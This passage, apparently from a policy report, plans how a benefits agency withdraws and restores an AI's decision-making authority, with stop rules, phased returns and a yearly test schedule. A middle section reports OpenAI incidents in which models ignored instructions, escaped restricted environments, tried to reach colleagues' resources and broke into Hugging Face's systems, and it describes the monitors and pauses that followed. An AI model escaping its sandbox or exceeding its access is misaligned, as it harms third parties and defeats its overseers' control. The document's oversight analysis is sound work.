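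The reactor's control rods had a design fault that matters especially for stop rules. When the operators inserted the rods to shut the reactor down, the rods at first increased the reaction in its lower part, which probably contributed decisively to its destruction. If the operators had not blocked the automatic shutdown, it might only have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier. By the time the test began, there may have been no safe way to stop it. A stop rule therefore has to apply while stopping is still safe, and the people who rely on it need to know what stopping will do.

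When the benefits agency stops a withdrawal, it usually returns authority to an AI that has no information about what has happened since the withdrawal began. Caseworkers decide 14,000 claims in ten days, and if the AI's records don't include their decisions, it may decide the same claims again. Paying one claimant in a hundred an extra €500 would cost €70,000. Staff should update those records every evening during the withdrawal so that the agency can stop it at any time.

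### Giving authority back

The director should have to approve the return of the AI's authority, even on the planned date. If authority returns automatically, the AI will get back everything it had before, whatever the test has revealed. The backlog keeps growing while a decision is delayed, so the director should meet the judge the day before the planned return. If a stop rule requires a faster return, the controller can restore the AI's previous permissions at once, and the director can review them within a week.

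Before the AI returns, the agency must repair anything that would make its work unsafe, such as missing decisions in its records. The agency can repair other faults later, such as incomplete instructions for manual payments, but the director should set a date for each one because nobody will notice them once the AI is working again.

For the first day or two after a long withdrawal, the AI should only advise, and caseworkers should check and sign its drafts. If 200 caseworkers each work seven hours a day and together sign 2,000 drafts, they have 42 minutes for each draft, compared with the hour it takes to decide a claim without the AI. At that pace a backlog of 6,000 claims stays the same size, so two days of checking add 12,000 claim-days to the 66,000 that the ten-day withdrawal causes anyway. The extra delay is reasonable if the supplier has updated the AI during the withdrawal. After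 a one-day withdrawal with no update, checking a few dozen decisions should be enough.

The agency should then restore functions one at a time, starting with those that others depend on, so that staff can trace a fault to its source. If sorting returns on Monday and eligibility on Tuesday, and the wrong claims reach caseworkers on Monday afternoon, sorting is probably the cause. Staff may have to withdraw all eight functions again to find the fault if they all return together.

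Some functions shouldn't return to the AI. If claimants understood the standard letters as well as the AI's, the agency can keep using the standard letters and have one less dependency to test. The decision is harder when a function's fallback failed, because the agency has the least control over the AI where people can't replace it. Until the fallback passes another test, the agency can return only part of the authority, for example by letting the AI prepare payments while a clerk releases them.

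### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI faced similar decisions several times in 2026, although it was responding to incidents rather than testing whether it could work without AI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post some results only to the company's Slack, but the model followed a benchmark's instructions instead, escaped its restricted environment and published the results on GitHub. After several such incidents, OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use.

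OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then reran a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

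Restoring less access than before and testing the repairs on the original failures were sensible. But rerunning old cases can't show how the model will behave in new ones, and OpenAI itself decided which failures were minor. In one failure it considered minor, the model tried for no good reason to get into other employees' computing resources, though it didn't succeed. An outside judge might have taken that more seriously.

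In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused the research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon allowed code execution again in a more limited form, then decided about each type of work separately, giving priority to safety research. On 18 August, it was still holding back a significant number of the paused runs, along with its largest planned training run. OpenAI (2026) said that it had also deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype involved in the break-in and restricted researchers' access to it.

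After the September incident, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. It would end the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and carrying out further attack tests. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026).

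The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after pausing them. In the attack tests, AI agents had found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had made the necessary fixes and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming. It also barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

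Announcing the conditions made it harder for OpenAI to end the pause just because it had become inconvenient. But the condition about attack tests was weak, because it required the company to run them but set no passing result. OpenAI also decided for itself whether it had met both conditions. Earlier in the year, METR and another outside evaluator, Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but three weeks after training resumed they had not verified the fixes. The benefits agency could write a stricter condition, such as "the AI resumes payments when the judge has seen 200 test payments go through without an error".

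### One year at the benefits agency

After a discussion exercise and a trial morning in one office, the agency's first full year could look like this.

| Time | What people do without the AI | Notice | Undecided claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All year | 10 percent of casework | Known to everyone | None |
| February | Sorting, letters, appeal summaries and rostering for two days | One month | None, if 40 people can do the extra work |
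| April to June | One function for one day | A known window, then 45 minutes | Up to 600 |
| September | Eligibility decisions for ten days | One month | 6,000 |
| October to November | Eligibility, calls, payments and fraud for one day | A known window, then 45 minutes | About 900 |

The practice share comes first because the other tests depend on it. Caseworkers who haven't decided a claim alone for two years would fail the February test because they lack practice, which the agency already knows. The agency should raise the share the next year if scores on unaided claims fall, and can lower it if caseworkers who practise less do equally well.

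The February withdrawal covers four functions at once but is otherwise mild, because everyone knows the date and the AI still decides eligibility. If the agency suspends practice for those two days, 160 caseworkers can decide all 2,000 claims with the AI. The other 40 have about eight minutes to sort each application and send a standard letter. On the second day, they also have to finish any work left from the first. Rostering can stay withdrawn for its full four-week cycle. If 40 people can't keep up even with a month's notice, the agency should repair the fallback and repeat the test before it tries any unannounced withdrawals.

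The unannounced spring withdrawal tests whether an office can start its fallback in 45 minutes. The agency withdraws only one function, drawn from its shuffled cards, because it doesn't yet know how people react to a surprise. If it draws payments, it limits the test to a small group of claimants. If the office does as well as it did in announced tests, the agency can withdraw more functions next time. If the office does much worse, people had probably prepared specially for the announced tests, and the agency should include more surprises the following year.

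The September withdrawal is the only one long enough to show whether caseworkers can keep up their pace. Ten days without the AI are already hard on claimants, so the withdrawal covers only one function and its start is announced. The stop rule applies if the wait reaches ten days, which would happen only if caseworkers averaged 1,000 claims a day or fewer. At 1,400 claims a day, the wait reaches only 4.3 days, and clearing the backlog at 2,500 claims a day then takes 12 days, plus any days on which the AI only advises. The agency should suspend practice until the backlog is cleared, because clearing it would otherwise take more than 15 days. Even with that suspension, each caseworker works without the AI for more than 30 days that year.

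If output is steady in September, the agency can skip this test the following year and instead withdraw the AI's authority over eligibility decisions in one office for seven weeks. If output is still falling in the second week, the agency needs the seven-week test even more, but it should first find out whether staff are tired or have run out of easy claims.

The autumn withdrawal is unannounced and covers the four most important functions, so it lasts only a day. Withdrawing the AI from calls and eligibility together leaves 880 claims undecided, or slightly more if some caseworkers help with payments. The payments test again covers only a small group of claimants, and fraud checks wait until the AI returns the next morning. The agency should hold this withdrawal only if it has repaired the faults found in the earlier ones. If the autumn withdrawal reveals a problem that no smaller test found,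 the agency should bring forward its first full withdrawal.

The agency should hold that full withdrawal in the second year, in place of the autumn test, and repeat it every two years at first, which is less often than the earlier calculations support. Two years would be the cheapest interval if a full withdrawal cost €1 million, including the harm to claimants, and only one fault in ten needed a full withdrawal to reveal it. If it cost €200,000 and the share of such faults were the same, the cheapest interval would be about 11 months. Nobody will know the real cost until the first one is over, so it is reasonable to start with the longer interval. If the first one causes little trouble, the agency should hold one every year.

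If the four withdrawals reveal two or more new faults, the agency should also test more often the next year. If the supplier replaces the AI with a new model, or the agency delegates a ninth function, the agency should go back to a trial morning in one office for the affected work, whatever the previous year's results were.
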